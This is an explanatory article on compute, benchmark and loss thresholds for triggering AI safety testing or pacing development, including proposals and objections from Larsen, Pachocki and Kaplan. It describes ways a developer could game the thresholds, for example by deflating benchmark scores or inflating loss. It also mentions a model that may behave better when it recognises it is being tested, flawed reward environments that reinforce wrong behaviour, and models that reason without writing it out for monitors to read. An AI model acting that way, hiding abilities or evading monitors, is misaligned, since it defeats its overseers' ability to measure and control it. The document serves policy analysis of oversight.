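A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought that a fourfold increase in effective compute might be too large a step if a model could nearly double its score on a realistic coding test without reaching it. The commenter suggested that Anthropic commit to a prediction, and revisit both the prediction method and the threshold if a model's score on a dangerous-capability test was at least 10% higher than the company's main metric had predicted. Anthropic would then at least know when the metric had stopped working.

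Another commenter described a loophole in which a developer trains three models in sequence. The first has N parameters and is trained on 20N tokens, which takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. The second has N/3 parameters and is trained on 180N tokens, which takes 360N² FLOP. It takes less compute to run than the first but is only about as good. The third has 3N parameters and is trained on 60N tokens, which takes 1,080N² FLOP. Each model uses three times as much training compute as the one before, so neither step reaches fourfold, yet the third model improves on the first by as much as a ninefold increase in compute normally would.

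The reply was that this argument uses actual compute. If a developer infers effective compute from performance, the first two models have the same effective compute and the last step is a ninefold jump, which triggers the tests. If the developer instead multiplies actual compute by a fixed gain for its recipe, the loophole stays open. The commenters didn't know which method Anthropic used. With either method, a developer can close the loophole by comparing each new model with the last fully tested model instead of its immediate predecessor.

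### Using benchmark scores directly

Thomas Larsen argued in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that companies should stop using effective compute in safety thresholds. He objected that Anthropic's first definition gave a metric without specifying the baseline techniques, the scale of the comparison, or how to treat post-training that improves task performance without improving loss. He also expected the concept to become harder to apply as models diverged from plain pretrained language models, for example if a new kind of system reasoned better but recalled less.

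Larsen instead suggests choosing a benchmark that is easy to run, such as GPQA, and doing the full tests whenever the score rises by 5%. The requirements of this rule are clear to everyone, and it needs no reference family or fitted curve.

A rule triggered by a five-point rise in benchmark score becomes less sensitive as the benchmark saturates. On the 198-question benchmark described earlier, with a floor of 25% and k = 2, a rise from 62.5% to 67.5% corresponds to 1.4 times as much compute, while a rise from 90% to 95% corresponds to 2.4 times as much. A model that already scores 96% can never trigger the rule again. Noise can also trigger the rule by mistake. A score in the middle of the range has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a five-point rise could easily be due to chance. Developers can reduce both problems by using several benchmarks and replacing them as they saturate, but they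 then need a way to join the old scale to the new one, such as the method used by the ECI.

Larsen accepts that benchmarks are easier to game than actual compute, the number of operations used in training. But he argues that effective compute is no better, because it also depends on a benchmark. A developer could make its model do badly on that benchmark and then report that effective compute hadn't grown. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to prefer actual compute to benchmarks, but not a reason to prefer effective compute to them. One commenter asked why companies didn't simply use actual compute. Larsen replied that after a large algorithmic improvement, two models with the same training compute could differ a lot in capability, and that a good threshold should track risk as closely as possible.

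### Thresholds in raw compute

Governments have mostly based their thresholds on raw training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes a US executive order, since withdrawn, that set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26. The main argument for these rules is that training compute gives an indication of a model's loss, capabilities and risks. Developers can also calculate it before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens, but they can't do this for loss or benchmark scores.

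On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he concluded a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient.

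backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes post-training, and worries about international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP, developers may soon be able to train a dangerous one on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more. In that case the threshold would still cover Anthropic's strongest models, for now.

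A threshold set at a fixed number of operations lets through more capable models as training recipes improve. If recipes get twice as efficient each year, the threshold has to fall tenfold about every 3.3 years to keep covering models of the same ability. Epoch AI's overall guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, in which case Anthropic's proposed reduction would offset only 12 months of improvement. Pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so even a threshold of 10^25 would narrowly miss it.

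Counting the operations has also become harder. According to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Developers now also spend compute on generating synthetic data, distilling larger models and training for reasoning, and the rules often leave this compute out. A developer that trains a small model on a large model's answers can therefore report much less compute than it took to produce the small model's capabilities.

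### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

Under the policies of 2023 and 2024, developers used effective compute to decide when to test a model. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using loss to slow development itself, an approach called pacing. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. The main weakness of a limit on raw compute is that it misses improvements in the pretraining recipe. A limit on loss would reflect them, because a better recipe lowers loss even when compute stays the same.

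Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits, according to Mowshowitz. Pachocki himself said that losses are hard to compare across companies, don't correspond to particular dangerous abilities, and leave out progress after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low they can go.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily by building a shared set of test text. They are more worried about progress after pretraining. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

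Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would transfer directly, because companies under a limit would move people and computing power into post-training, so progress at a fixed loss would probably be faster than it is today.

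A limit also lets developers keep improving their pretraining methods without using them in a large run. Larsen and colleagues call these accumulated improvements an overhang. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, that company could apply all of them at once, and someone could leak or steal them in the meantime. They still favour the proposal because even a temporary delay gives more time, and other measures could restrict the build-up.

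### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing AI development but objects to basing a limit on pretraining loss. His first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

He also argues that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, and switching to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't train the model on next-token loss. None of these has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To get a lower ECI score, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a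 lie.

Larsen and colleagues give a simple example of such gaming. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. A developer could raise the loss less noticeably by making a model a thousand times less likely to predict certain tokens. If those tokens make up one in 200 of the test text, the average loss rises by ln(1000)/200 ≈ 0.035 nats, more than OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year and a half before 2026. The developer could then restore those tokens' probabilities in post-training.

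Auditors could look for tricks like this by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. But they would often have to judge intent, because developers have legitimate reasons to change tokenizers or train a model to predict several tokens at once, and both can change the measured loss.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training strengthens that behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed environments to some of its recent incidents.

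As further evidence, Kaplan published misalignment scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same round of post-training. Lower scores are better.

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger base models produced better-behaved finished models, but four models are not much evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The audit didn't compare light with heavy reinforcement learning on the same base, which is the choice a limit on loss would affect.

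Stronger pretraining also poses a safety risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives human and automated monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve with pretraining too. There is much stronger evidence for his objection about missed reinforcement learning than for his ranking of the two dangers.

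### Which models each trigger gets wrong

A trigger can miss a model that needs testing, or it can flag one that doesn't.

| Trigger | Models it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Strong models from efficient recipes | Weak models from wasteful recipes |
| Pretraining loss | Reasoning models such as o1, if the developer has already tested a model with the same base | Sparse models whose lower loss comes mostly from better recall |
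| One benchmark | Models near its ceiling, or with dangerous abilities that it doesn't cover | Models that saw the questions in training |
| An index of benchmarks | Specialised models that are dangerous in one field and average in the rest | Models tuned to the benchmarks in the index |

If a rule only decides when to run tests, it makes sense to run them when any one of several measures crosses its threshold, because an unnecessary test takes some staff time, but a model that goes untested could be dangerous. This also makes the rule harder to game, because a developer would have to keep every measure below its threshold.

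False alarms do far more harm when the rule limits what a company may train, but combining measures still helps. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would stop GPT-4.5 but allow o3, while a limit of 145 on the AECI would stop o3 but allow GPT-4.5, so a developer subject to both limits could release neither model.

The best argument for keeping loss as one of the measures is that it is available before reinforcement learning starts. A benchmark index covers the finished model, which the company's own staff may already be using for research by then. Loss can also change when benchmark scores don't, as in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster with no matching break in the ECI. A sharp fall in loss is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a model, though the tests are still needed when loss hasn't changed.

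Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three measures: a capability index for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting such evaluators.

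These measurements would work alongside a waiting period proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This rule also needs a way to measure which new models count as frontier models.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that companies spend on capabilities research, which wouldn't require measuring capability. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and independent auditors would check the disclosures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement,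 by about a year. A saturated benchmark or a flat base-model loss wouldn't affect the cap. However, auditors would have to decide which research counts as capabilities research, and the cap wouldn't show whether any particular model was dangerous.
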